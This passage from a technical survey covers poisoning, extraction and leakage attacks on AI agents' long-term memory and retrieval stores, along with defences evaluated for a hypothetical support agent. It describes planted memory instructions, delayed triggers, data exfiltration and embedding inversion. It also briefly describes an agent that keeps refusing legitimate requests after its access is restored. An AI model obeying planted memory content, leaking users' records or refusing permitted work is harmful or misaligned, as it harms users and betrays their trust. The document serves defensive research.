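| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

Each value in the end-to-end columns is the product of the two measured rates for that class, and the bottom row shows the averages across classes. By this calculation, attacks on Hermes succeed about eight times as often. Leaving out the extra class barely changes Hermes's averages, so that class doesn't explain the gap.

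Hermes's looser write policy and low compaction threshold explain part of the gap. The difference in write rates is largest for plausible facts, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and Hermes 65%. Such facts contain no command, so whether the agent stores them depends almost entirely on its judgement of what is worth keeping.

Dash and colleagues attribute the rest to Hermes's automatic loading of memory, which OpenClaw lacks. A stored explicit command changed behaviour 86% of the time on Hermes and 44% on OpenClaw. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared the two agents with their default settings rather than changing one setting at a time, so it's unclear how much safer Hermes would become if it stopped loading memory automatically.

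OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but followed them much less often once stored. The two attacks were about equally successful end to end, so comparing them by write rate alone would give the wrong ranking.

The benchmark's design limits how widely these numbers apply. It used only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers pasted the attacker's text into the prompt and labelled it as external data, so the agent never fetched it through a real tool. Every follow-up question was related to the stored record. Pulipaka and colleagues found low rates for unrelated questions, which suggests that the average across all of a user's sessions would be lower.

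### Attacks on real products

Security researchers have demonstrated these attacks on several products. *SpAIware* (Herrador and Rehberger, 2025) describes one in which untrusted content planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker. OpenAI closed the route used to send the data out, but that alone didn't stop untrusted content from writing to memory.

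Rehberger then attacked Gemini, as he describes in *Hacking Gemini's memory with prompt injection and delayed tool invocation* (2025). A document contained instructions for Gemini to save false facts about the user after the user's next ordinary reply. The delay made it look as if the user had asked for the save. MPBench's conditional commands work the same way and had the highest end-to-end rate on both agents.

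Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, attacked a test agent built on Amazon Bedrock. Its report, *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), describes how instructions from a web page ended up in the summary of a session. Bedrock added this summary to the prompt in later sessions, and the agent then sent the user's data to the attacker.

In Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code, code from a copied project tampered with the memory files directly, so a check on what the model decides to save wouldn't have caught it.

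All four are demonstrations by researchers, so they show what was possible but not whether anyone had used them against real victims. Microsoft's Defender researchers reported evidence of actual use in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026). Over 60 days, they found about 50 different prompts with which 31 companies tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. The companies typically hid the prompt behind a button that offered to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the assistant with a prompt that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source.

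Microsoft counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many assistants saved the recommendation or how many users got biased advice. The companies were ordinary businesses trying to plant recommendations for themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial recommendations were among the easiest false memories to plant, while instructions to leak data were among the hardest.

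## Controlling what long-term memory accepts and recalls

The support company can try to stop a poisoned record when the agent saves it, when a search recalls it or when the agent acts on it. The company will need controls at several of these points, because the ones researchers have tested either let some attacks through or stop the agent from doing part of its job.

### Limiting what the agent may save

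The simplest control is a short list of what the agent may store. The support agent could save a customer's operating system, product version, preferred contact method and links to past tickets. It would not store refund rights, bank details or instructions of any kind. Dash and colleagues recommend a narrow policy like this as the first line of defence because, of their two agents, OpenClaw has the stricter policy and stored far fewer attacks than Hermes.

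The list works best as a form that a program checks. If the operating-system field accepts only "Windows", "macOS" or "Linux", the program will reject a false refund policy entered there. A list that exists only in the system prompt can't guarantee this.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how much four such prompts help against sleeper memory poisoning. The first, a plain rule, told the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content. The second was an optimised rule, whose wording an automated search had improved against attacks. The third put tags around outside content with a strict reminder not to save anything from it, and the fourth combined these tags with the plain rule. The table gives the write rate for false facts meant to change conversations. The number after each slash is for an adapted attack, which the researchers generated with access to the defended prompt.

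| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Plain rule | 96.8% / 93.2% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 89.4% / 96.6% |
| Optimised rule | 0.0% / 2.6% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% |
| Tags | 69.6% / 84.0% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% |
| Tags and plain rule | 16.0% / 26.4% | 1.8% / 2.6% | 3.4% / 3.0% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

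(For the adapted attack on DeepSeek's optimised rule, the paper's text gives 21.8% instead.) On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every defence except the plain rule kept the write rate at 0.2% or less.

The optimised rule looks nearly perfect on Kimi until the attacker adapts to it, and tags work on Kimi but not on DeepSeek. A company therefore has to test these defences on its own model, against an attacker who knows the prompt. The prompts interfere little with normal use, since models with the plain or optimised rule still saved memories when users directly asked them to.

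Because the support company runs an open-weight model, it could also look for attacks in the model's internal activations. Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers on such activations to separate poisoned documents from clean ones. With 125 training documents, the classifiers ranked a poisoned document above a clean one more than 95% of the time. The company can't tell from that figure how many false alarms it would get, which matters a great deal when poisoned writes are rare.

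### Injection filters and false alarms

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on MPBench as released, then retested three of them after retraining or adapting them to memory poisoning. "Explicit attacks" are explicit commands, conditional commands and repeated claims, and "plausible content" covers false facts, false precedents and poisoned procedures.

| Filter | All attacks caught | False alarms | Explicit attacks caught | Plausible content caught |
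|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

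PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model to look for injections, performed best among the filters as released, but adapting it made it slightly worse. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks. Even after retraining, every filter missed more than half of the plausible content.

Torres and colleagues got a similar result for explicit attacks but a much worse one for plausible ones. Their version of PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of GhostWriter messages worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. Attackers can choose their wording, so the 6% figure is a better guide to how well the defense would work against them.

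Suppose the support agent makes 100,000 writes, of which 100 are poisoned. If PromptArmor's rates per input also hold per write, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.6767\times100}{0.6767\times100+0.01\times99{,}900}\approx\frac{68}{68+999}\approx6\%.$$

At two minutes per alert, staff would spend about 36 hours reviewing 1,067 alerts to find 68 poisoned records, and another 32 would still be in memory. This estimate is also rough. All the false-alarm rates in the table are consistent with a sample of 300 harmless inputs. If that was the sample size, the 1.00% rate is based on three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The share of alerts that identify poisoned records would then be about 25% at the lowest rate and 2% at the highest.

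The same filter makes more sense as an automatic block. If the agent drops every flagged write without review, the company loses 1% of its legitimate notes, most of which will be minor. The 32 missed records remain a problem with or without review.

### Blocking writes by source

A filter has to evaluate the text, but the harness can block a write based only on where the text came from. Piet and colleagues tested two such source-based controls against Trojan Hippo, along with a length limit and a control on sending email. The first saves only the user's own messages, which keeps the agent's replies and tool results out of memory. The second is stricter and saves nothing for the rest of a session once the agent has read the inbox. The length limit cuts each record to 80 characters, which may be too short to hold both an instruction and its trigger. The email control lets the agent save anything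 but blocks outgoing email in any session where the agent has read the inbox or recalled a memory derived from it.

For each defence, the automated search could look for an attack email that got past it. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, again after 100 harmless sessions. "Tasks" is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Search over past conversations: attacks / tasks | Mem0: attacks / tasks |
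|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 99% | 80% / 94% |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% / 89% | 10% / 76% |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 5% / 71% | 5% / 66% |
| 80-character limit | 30% / 89% | 20% / 79% |
| Block outgoing email after untrusted content | 0% / 71% | 0% / 65% |

A 5% rate here is a single success. Gemini leaked data at that rate even without memory, so some of the remaining successes may not involve memory.

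The average scores don't show which tasks fail. With search over past conversations, two of the defences score 71% because each completely breaks two of the seven kinds of task. One saves nothing after the agent reads the inbox, which breaks tasks that need to recall what an email said. The other blocks outgoing email, which breaks tasks that read mail and then send some. A company that never sends email through its agent would lose little from that block.

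Saving only the user's messages mainly stops the agent from recalling its own earlier answers, such as a study plan it drew up. Success on tasks that depend on those answers fell from 95% to 25%. But on Mem0, success on two other kinds of task rose by 42 percentage points because the memory held less clutter. The length limit was the weakest defence. It didn't weaken the attack at all on the agent that kept its own list, because the search found an instruction short enough to fit within the limit.

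The support agent can't adopt either source control unchanged, because Piet and colleagues assume that the user is honest. A customer who falsely claims to be exempt from refund checks is the user, so a memory limited to user messages would still store the claim. Every ticket is untrusted text, so an agent that couldn't save anything after reading untrusted text would never save anything. The support agent can still enforce its rules outside the model, as Piet and colleagues do. They couldn't apply the user-only rule to the agent that kept its own list, because an injection could control what the agent wrote there.

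### AM-Sentry's scoring rules

Torres and colleagues designed AM-Sentry to defend against GhostWriter. A language model scores each proposed record, and ordinary code then decides whether to accept it. AM-Sentry has three write policies, each of which can run with or without a screen at recall, giving six configurations.

The mildest policy asks the model only whether the record will be useful later. The middle policy asks for four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, origin $o$ (1 for the user, 0.2 for untrusted email) and type $t$ (1 for an instruction, 0 for a fact). It saves the record if

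$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4\quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o)<0.6.$$

These formulas can let false information into memory. A fact has $t=0$, so it always passes the second test, whoever sent it. If the model rates a stranger's false refund policy as essential ($u=1$) and completely unreliable ($r=0$), the policy still scores 0.6 on the first test and enters memory.

Under the strictest policy, a model applies a seven-point checklist to each record. It rejects any record that could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, then scores the other records on points such as source, sensitivity and contradictions with other memories. If a record passes, a second model looks for signs that an injection has manipulated the first model.

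The mildest policy admitted about 97% of GhostWriter messages worded as facts or polite requests on GPT-5.4-mini, and the middle one admitted at least 71%. The strictest admitted 15% on average across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. It admitted 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, so a company can't save money here by using a weak judge.

### Confirmation and quarantine

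If an agent asks the user to approve each save, the request must appear outside the conversation, so that a conditional command can't turn an ordinary "yes" into approval. The chat page should show the exact record and its source next to a button, and only a click on that button should count as approval.

A click shows that the customer agreed to the record, but not that the record is true. A customer's confirmation is enough to record a preference for email, but not an exemption from refund checks. If the agent asks for confirmation too often, customers will probably also start clicking without reading.

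A member of staff can decide whether to store records with more serious consequences. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, in which people audit proposed memories before the system locks them against further changes. Human review suits saved procedures because there are fewer of them than customer notes.

Quarantine keeps unchecked records in a separate store that recall doesn't search. The system deletes them after a set period, such as 30 days, unless a member of staff or an independent source confirms them. If the agent finds a fix for a new error on a forum, it can use the fix in that session, but it has to find the fix again for the next customer unless staff have approved it.

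### Source labels that survive summarising and merging

From the start, each record needs a label with its origin, version, sensitivity and date, and each derived record also needs links to its source records. As before, a derived record gets no more trust than its least trusted source.

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), as Lin and colleagues summarise it, enforces this by keeping signed records of where each memory came from and what the agent derived from it. It checks these records before a sensitive action. If the support agent uses a summary to justify a refund, the check can trace the summary to a stranger's page and block the refund.

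The difficult step is deciding which sources influenced a summary. MemLineage's guarantee holds only if the relevant links between texts score above an attribution threshold, a minimum score for how much one text contributed to another. If a stranger's sentence changed the summary but scored below that threshold, the gate could miss the connection.

TMA-NM (Louck, 2026) addresses three ways a false claim can seem to gain authority. A summary can omit its source, the agent can write it into a trusted tool and read it back as that tool's output, or the agent can collect several records that agree because they all come from the same page. TMA-NM ties authority to an authenticated origin or an explicit endorsement, so notes derived from a page can authorise no more than the page itself, however many there are and however they are worded.

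Louck checked the rule in a bounded TLA+ model, using a program to search the states of a simplified version of the system up to a size limit. A separate argument extends the result by showing that no step can break the rule if it held before that step. Both assume that the real system labels origins correctly. Lin and colleagues report neither attack rates nor loss of usefulness for TMA-NM or MemLineage, so how much either one reduces usefulness in practice remains an open question.

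### Checks at recall

Some poisoned records will get into memory anyway, and the next chance to stop them is when a search returns them. A-MemGuard (Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the records with each other:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the task.
2. The model works out a separate line of reasoning from each one.
3. If one line of reasoning disagrees with the others, the system treats its memory as suspicious.
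4. The system saves each detected attack as a lesson for later tasks.

For example, the support agent recalls five past refunds. Four lead it to check the billing system before paying, but the fifth leads it to pay at once because a similar ticket "passed validation". The fifth record stands out from the other four, even though its text may look harmless on its own.

Piet and colleagues cite a reduction of more than 95% in attack success with A-MemGuard. But its comparison of memories relies on most of the recalled ones being legitimate, and an attack such as MemoryGraft can supply a large share of them. Torres and colleagues point out that A-MemGuard doesn't suit memories of facts. A note that a customer uses Linux contains no reasoning to compare, and there may be no other note about the customer's operating system. A-MemGuard therefore fits the support agent's records of past tasks better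 than its customer notes. It also needs extra model calls, because the model has to reason from each memory separately.

AM-Sentry's recall screen checks each record against the current request. It drops records that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. It also drops instructions unless their source is trusted. With the strictest write policy and this screen, GhostWriter's end-to-end rate averaged less than 12% on the three larger models and 20% on Llama. The screen also brought the rates under the two milder policies to about the same level.

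The defence lowered answer quality only slightly in a simulated five-day work week. On the A-Mem memory system, a 0-to-1 score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01–0.04 on most models. The company also pays for one or two judge calls per write and more at recall. The main weakness of the evidence is that the attackers didn't know about the defence. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights by intuition.

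A record can be relevant but wrong to follow. Lin and colleagues give the example of an old policy, which an auditor may need to read but which shouldn't guide current work. Each of the support agent's records therefore needs an expiry date or a link to its replacement. Recalled records can also conflict with each other, even if each is fine alone. MemGov (Christou and colleagues, 2026) checks a limited set of recalled records against rules about which may appear together, and returns either a compatible set or a list of the conflicts.

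In a 2026 study by Karunanidhi that Lin and colleagues cite, plain false statements got past content screening. Stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but they could also exclude legitimate evidence, as in a retrieval store.

### Separating information from permission

The last control is a rule that a stored note may inform an action but not authorise it. For example, a note that a customer is exempt from refund checks can give the agent a reason to look up the customer's account, but the refund tool should rely only on the billing system's records.

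The rule also covers checks that the agent skips. A note in memory might record that staff verified a customer's identity last week, which would let the agent change an address without checking again. Proof-of-Execution Memory (Rahman and Kim, 2026) requires the agent to find a receipt for the earlier check, written by the trusted software that ran it, rather than rely on the note alone.

PerMIT (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a user's confirmation just as narrow by tying it to an exact value and a particular tool. When a customer confirms an email address for replies, the agent can't use that confirmation to send a refund there or to write to a different address. A computer-checked proof covers this for a single user, but the version for larger communities needs further assumptions about probabilities.

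Piet and colleagues' block on outgoing email is the strictest version of the rule, and they prove that it stops Trojan Hippo from sending out data. The proof assumes that the harness identifies every tool that can return untrusted text and labels every memory correctly. For the support agent, the block would stop all replies by email, because every session starts with an untrusted ticket. Tracking individual values, as CaMeL and FIDES do, avoids this problem, as do the fixed limits on refunds and emails.

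### Five requirements for a memory system

Lin and colleagues turn these controls into five requirements that an auditor can test. In their notation, $M_t$ is the memory at time $t$ and $m$ is one record in it.

- **Write authorisation:** every record has an authenticated source that was allowed to write it. Formally, $\text{src}(m)\neq\bot$ and $\text{auth}_W(\text{src}(m),m,t_w(m))=1$, where $\bot$ means that the source is missing and $t_w(m)$ is the time of writing. An auditor runs known attacks and counts how many get into memory at a fixed rate of false alarms.
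- **Visible provenance:** an auditor can trace every record back to the original write, through all summaries and merges. The measure is the share of records for which this works.
- **Retrieval scoped to the principal:** a search returns only records that the requester may see. A principal $\pi$ is the user, agent or organisation that holds the permission, and $R(q,\pi,M_t)\subseteq\{m\in M_t:\pi\in\text{scope}(m)\}$ must hold for every query $q$. An auditor searches under different identities and counts what leaks.
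- **Rollback:** the operator can restore an earlier state without bringing back records or permissions that someone has since removed.
- **Verified forgetting:** after a deletion, the chance that a probe recovers the content is at most $\varepsilon$, a limit that the auditor sets before the test. The result applies only to the probes and routes that the auditor tried.

An empty memory would pass the first three tests automatically, so Lin and colleagues also require the agent to reach a minimum score on tasks that need memory. They set this minimum above the agent's score with memory switched off.

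A system can meet all five and still pay out on a false claim. If the company lets customers write to their own notes, the customer's exemption claim has an authenticated and permitted source, a complete history and the right scope. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that before using a stored value, a system must also check the value's factual basis and the permission to act.

### Settings for the support agent

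These settings would suit the support agent. Their drawbacks are judgements about ordinary support work, and the company should check them against its own tickets.

| Point | Setting | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A form with fixed fields for each customer; no entitlements, payment details or instructions | Customers repeat anything unusual about their set-up |
| Write | A button to confirm a new preference, with the source shown | One click per saved preference |
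| Write | An automatic block on whatever the injection filter flags | About 1% of legitimate notes, at PromptArmor's reported rate |
| Write | Quarantine for fixes found on web pages, and staff approval for saved procedures | Later customers wait longer for a new fix; staff time |
| Storage | Separate summaries for the customer's text and for outside text, each with its sources | An extra model call per session |
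| Recall | A search limited to the current customer's notes, with expiry dates | Colleagues at the same client may explain the same problem twice |
| Recall | A comparison of reasoning before the agent reuses a past procedure | Slower answers on complicated tickets |
| Action | Refund rights read from the billing system each time | Staff must enter every exception there |

If the company can implement only one of these at first, it should choose the billing check, because it stops a false exemption from triggering a refund even when every earlier control has failed. Customers with a genuine exception will notice the check most. If an employee promises a customer a late refund in a chat but forgets to enter it in the billing system, the agent will refuse to pay, even though its notes may link to the conversation in which the employee made the promise.

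## Stopping retrieval stores and long-term memory from leaking

Checking refund rights against the billing system stops a false note from costing money, but the support agent can still leak private information. Its customer notes describe people's systems and complaints, and its document store may include pages the company wrote only for staff.

Some of the most damaging secrets don't need to be in either store. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer describes finding API keys, credentials and sensitive documents in plain text in the memory of coding agents he was using. Latimer runs an agent memory company, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but anyone can check for it by searching their own agent's notes for strings that look like keys.

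### Making an agent repeat what it retrieved

Once a search returns a record, the model can repeat it as easily as use it. According to *InjecMEM* (2026), earlier extraction attacks exploited this with a question containing a cue to steer the search towards the records the attacker wanted and a request to repeat whatever came back.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack on agents that save users' past requests as examples for later tasks. The attacker has an ordinary account and can only send queries. A plain request to repeat the examples may fail because many agents write code or click on web pages instead of chatting. Each MEXTRA query therefore combines a "locator", which specifies the stored requests as the content to return, with an "aligner", which specifies the agent's normal form of output. A shopping agent, for example, may type other users'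 requests into a search box. A language model writes many variants of the query to retrieve different records. With 30 queries and 200 records in each agent's memory, the attack recovered 50 requests from a medical-records agent and 26 from a shopping agent.

*ADAM* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts each question to the earlier answers. It estimates which subjects the memory covers and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose what to ask next. If the support agent's first answers mention payroll software, the attacker might then ask about payroll errors.

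The paper reports success rates of up to 100%. Lin and colleagues explain that an attempt counts as a success if it recovers at least one record the attacker hasn't seen before. An attacker who made 50 attempts on a store of 1,000 notes and got one new note each time would score 100% while holding only 5% of the notes. To judge the damage, a company also needs to know what share of the store was recovered and how many questions it took.

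Document stores face similar attacks. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) cites two, RAG-Thief and IKEA. RAG-Thief uses text it has already obtained to ask for the passages around it, while IKEA asks ordinary-sounding questions and collects the facts in the answers. The same paper notes that attackers face an extra obstacle when search is one of an agent's tools, because the model first decides whether to search and then writes its own query, which may drop the attacker's cue. In *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that stores that hold a graph are also highly vulnerable, even under strict limits on the number of queries.

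Giving each customer a separate memory blocks MEXTRA and ADAM on the support agent, because a search can then return only that customer's notes. The company can't separate the documents this way, since every customer needs the same manuals, so it has to keep staff-only pages out of any search made for a customer.

Weaker measures only slow the attacker down. A filter that looks for copied sentences misses paraphrases. If each question retrieves five passages, seeing all 100,000 passages in the store takes at least 20,000 questions, so a limit on questions makes it harder to copy the whole store. But an attacker who wants one passage about an unreleased product may need only a few questions.

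Saving less detail also helps. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), also circulated as *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents*, describes a test that plants a random string in one session and later tries to extract it with direct, indirect and jailbreak questions. The paper reports that summarising memories substantially reduced extraction and reduced personalisation only slightly. However, the test counts only exact copies of the string, so a summary that drops a customer's account number but still mentions their lawsuit would pass.

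### Confirming that a record exists

Sometimes an attacker only needs to know whether a record exists, not what it contains. For example, a competitor may want to know whether a certain company has reported a data breach to the support agent. An attacker who already suspects that such a record is there can use membership inference to test for it.

Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, apply it to the memory of chat agents. Their attack asks several questions meant to retrieve the suspected record and combines the evidence from the answers. They tested it with three levels of access: an attacker may see only the agent's replies, or also the probabilities the model gives each token, or also a trace of what the search retrieved. The attack consistently did better than earlier methods. The support company can withhold the second and third levels by not showing customers token probabilities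 or retrieval logs, but its chat page might reveal part of a trace by accident, for example by listing the notes behind each answer.

An attacker who has a copy of a document can test whether it is also in an agent's document store, using the "interrogation attack" described in *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The attacker asks about 30 natural questions that the agent could answer only if the document were in its store, and many correct answers suggest that the document is there. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier attacks, for less than $0.02 per document. Simple detectors flagged the earlier attacks' questions up to 76 times as often as this attack's, so a filter for suspicious questions is unlikely to be enough.

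How much the attacker learns depends on what they already suspected. Say an attack recognises 50% of stored records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the attacker thought beforehand that a record was in the store with probability $\pi$, a positive result raises this to

$$\frac{0.5\,\pi}{0.5\,\pi+0.01\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The attack raises a 50% suspicion to 98%, but it raises a random guess with a 0.1% chance of being right to only about 5%. It is therefore most dangerous when used to confirm a rumour about a named company.

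Giving each customer a separate memory stops one customer from testing whether the agent has stored another's notes. Shared documents have no comparable fix, because an agent that answers from a document also gives evidence that it has the document. A document whose existence is confidential shouldn't be in a store that customers can search.

### Rebuilding text from embeddings

A thief who copies the support company's whole index gets the passages, their embeddings, and metadata such as customer names and dates. Some companies keep the text in-house and send only the embeddings to an outside search service, assuming that nobody can read them.

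Vec2Text, an attack that Morris and colleagues (2023) describe in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption was wrong. It uses one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. After each correction, it embeds the new guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding. Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model and passages of up to 128 tokens, it recovered only 8% exactly, but an attacker may not need every word. On short clinical notes, it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names.

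Vec2Text needs access to the embedding model, both to train the attack and to check each guess. A later method, vec2vec, removes that requirement. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a translator that converts embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker controls. The attacker needs the stolen embeddings and a separate collection of similar text, but no text paired with its embedding from the unknown model. For some pairs of models, the translated embeddings revealed information about up to 80% of the documents. That figure counts documents that leaked some information, such as a name or a fact, and doesn't measure how much of their text the attack rebuilt.

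Adding random noise to each embedding makes it harder to invert but may also change the search results. Morris and colleagues found that a noise level of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2%, while BLEU, a score for how closely the rebuilt text matched the original, dropped from 80 to 10. At 0.1, the search stopped working. An attacker who trains on noisy embeddings might rebuild the text more accurately than the one they tested, so the lower noise level may protect less than these scores suggest.

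Another option is to apply a secret rotation $Q$ to all embeddings. Because a rotation doesn't change lengths or angles,

$$(Qq)\cdot(Qp)=q\cdot p,$$

and every similarity score stays the same. In the earlier two-number example, a quarter turn moves the refund question from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8) and the refund policy from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), and they still score 0.96. The search loses nothing, but the thief still gets the exact arrangement of the passages. Since vec2vec works by matching such arrangements, a rotation may not hold up for long.

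Ordinary disk encryption doesn't affect search quality either. It protects a stolen disk, but not a running server, which decrypts the index to search it. Some systems can search without decrypting, at a higher computing cost. Even then the server may learn something, as *More Than You Expect!* (2026) demonstrates with an attack called SAGE. The attacker watches an encrypted store at work and sees only which record identifiers each search returns. If $Q_j$ is the set of queries that return record $r_j$, the attacker can count

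$$|Q_j|\quad\text{and}\quad|Q_j\cap Q_\ell|.$$

If two records each come back for 40 queries, and 30 of those queries return both, the records are probably about similar things. Over many queries, an attacker can use these counts to find groups of related records, but needs outside knowledge to tell what a group is about. The attack works only if the server can link identifiers from one query to the next.

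For the support company, strictly limiting access to the index matters more than any of these techniques. If the company uses an outside search service, it should treat the embeddings as if they were the documents.

### Searches that return another customer's notes

If the support agent keeps every customer's notes in one index, it can leak one customer's information to another without an attack. Two customers with the same payroll error have similar notes, so the second customer's question can retrieve the first customer's note. The model then has no basis for withholding the note.

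MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues that Lin and colleagues describe, traced leaks between synthetic users to this kind of pooled search. Each of three fixes blocked the leak by itself:

| Fix | When it acts | Main drawback for the support company |
|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each customer | Before the search | Thousands of small stores to maintain |
| A filter on the owner's name | As part of the search | Every search must include it |
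| An ownership check on the returned notes | After the search, before the model reads them | Other customers' notes take up places in the results |

The drawback in the last row can make the agent forgetful. Suppose a search returns the five closest notes and four belong to other customers. The check removes those four and leaves the model with one. If only 20% of similar notes belong to the right customer, the program has to fetch about 25 to end up with five on average. A filter that works during the search returns five straight away, if the customer has that many. (With an approximate index, a very narrow filter can make the search miss some close matches, so the company should test this as well.)

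Engineers disagree about whether it is safe to filter records after the search. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that this approach can still leak records and that the database itself should enforce the separation. MemLeak's results show that filtering after the search can work when it covers everything the search returns. The post's advice is still sound, because a program often has more than one way to read a record, and a developer can forget to add the filter to one of them.

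*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) documents such a case. A company's agents were divided into groups called fleets, and only agents with a trust level of 2 or more were supposed to read another fleet's memory. The service correctly identified an agent with trust level 1 but still gave it another fleet's record when the agent requested it by ID number. The code for these requests checked only that the record belonged to the same company. After a fix on 31 May 2026, all 36 attempts by a level-1 agent failed.

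Error messages for requests by ID can also leak information. If the system returns "not found" for a missing record and "not allowed" for someone else's, an attacker can find out which records exist. The review interface of *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, returns the same response in both cases.

AWS advises customers to restrict each agent through both its access permissions and its code, so that one mistake doesn't expose everyone's data. For example, the support company could have the database filter notes by owner, then check the notes again before the model reads them. The program must take the customer's identity from the login, because a customer can type any name into a chat.

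These checks don't cover some shared data, such as a cache that saves finished answers and reuses them for similar questions. According to the tianpan.co post, such a cache can give one customer an answer written for another unless the cache key includes the customer's identity.

Saved procedures can also leak private information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that learns one scientist's methods and writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may reveal unpublished work. The support agent's procedures come from real tickets, so the employee who approves them should also remove customers' details.

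### An out-of-date permission

A filter can work correctly and still rely on outdated permissions. Suppose the support company lets a reseller read a document about an unfixed security flaw. On Monday, the import program copies the document into the retrieval store, together with the list of people who may read it. The reseller's contract ends on Wednesday, and staff remove its access in the document system. The import program won't run again until Sunday, so until then the filter will still let the reseller retrieve the document.

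On Thursday, someone at the reseller asks about the affected feature. The filter finds the reseller on Monday's list, the search returns the document, and the agent explains the flaw. Filtering before the search doesn't help here, because the store has the wrong list.

The company can fix this with a second check. The program uses the copied list to narrow the search, then checks in the document system whether the person may still read each of the five passages. That adds at most five look-ups per question. If the document system doesn't respond, the program should leave the passages out, so the agent will sometimes fail to answer a legitimate question.

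Copies saved elsewhere need the same treatment. If the agent explained the flaw on Tuesday and saved its answer in the reseller's notes, the note passes the ownership check because it belongs to the reseller. Linking the note to the original document lets the second check cover both.

To test for such failures, Lin and colleagues propose running three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses and then regains it. The third version can reveal an agent that keeps refusing a legitimate request because it remembers the earlier refusal.

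### Permission to retrieve and permission to disclose

All the checks so far control whether the agent may read a record for a given person, but not whom it may then tell. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) makes this distinction by measuring leakage at the outputs an attacker can see rather than at the store. A record might leak through a reply, an email or a web request.

An attacker can get at these outputs through the rightful owner's session. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) studies agents that keep each user's memory separate but connect to outside tools. A malicious tool can get the agent to hand over memories when the user calls on it, and the separation doesn't help because the agent is reading its own user's records. In one scenario, a single trigger keeps the attack going for the rest of the session. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026)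 describes a web page that makes an agent spell out its memory in the addresses it requests. EchoLeak and Trojan Hippo likewise sent out data that the agent had permission to read. The limits on emails and web requests that protect the context window are also the right control here.

Data can also leak without an attacker. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) point out that agents handling ordinary tasks may reproduce sensitive information in ways the user didn't intend. Suppose a customer tells the support agent that she will be in hospital in May, so that it can plan an upgrade around her absence. In April, she asks it to draft an email to a colleague about the upgrade, and the draft mentions the hospital. The agent was allowed to retrieve the note, but it shouldn't have included her health information in an email to someone who had no right to it.

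*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) analyses a similar case using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that these norms depend on the type of information, its sender, recipient and subject, and the terms on which it is shared. In the hospital example, changing only the recipient and the terms is enough to violate the customer's privacy.

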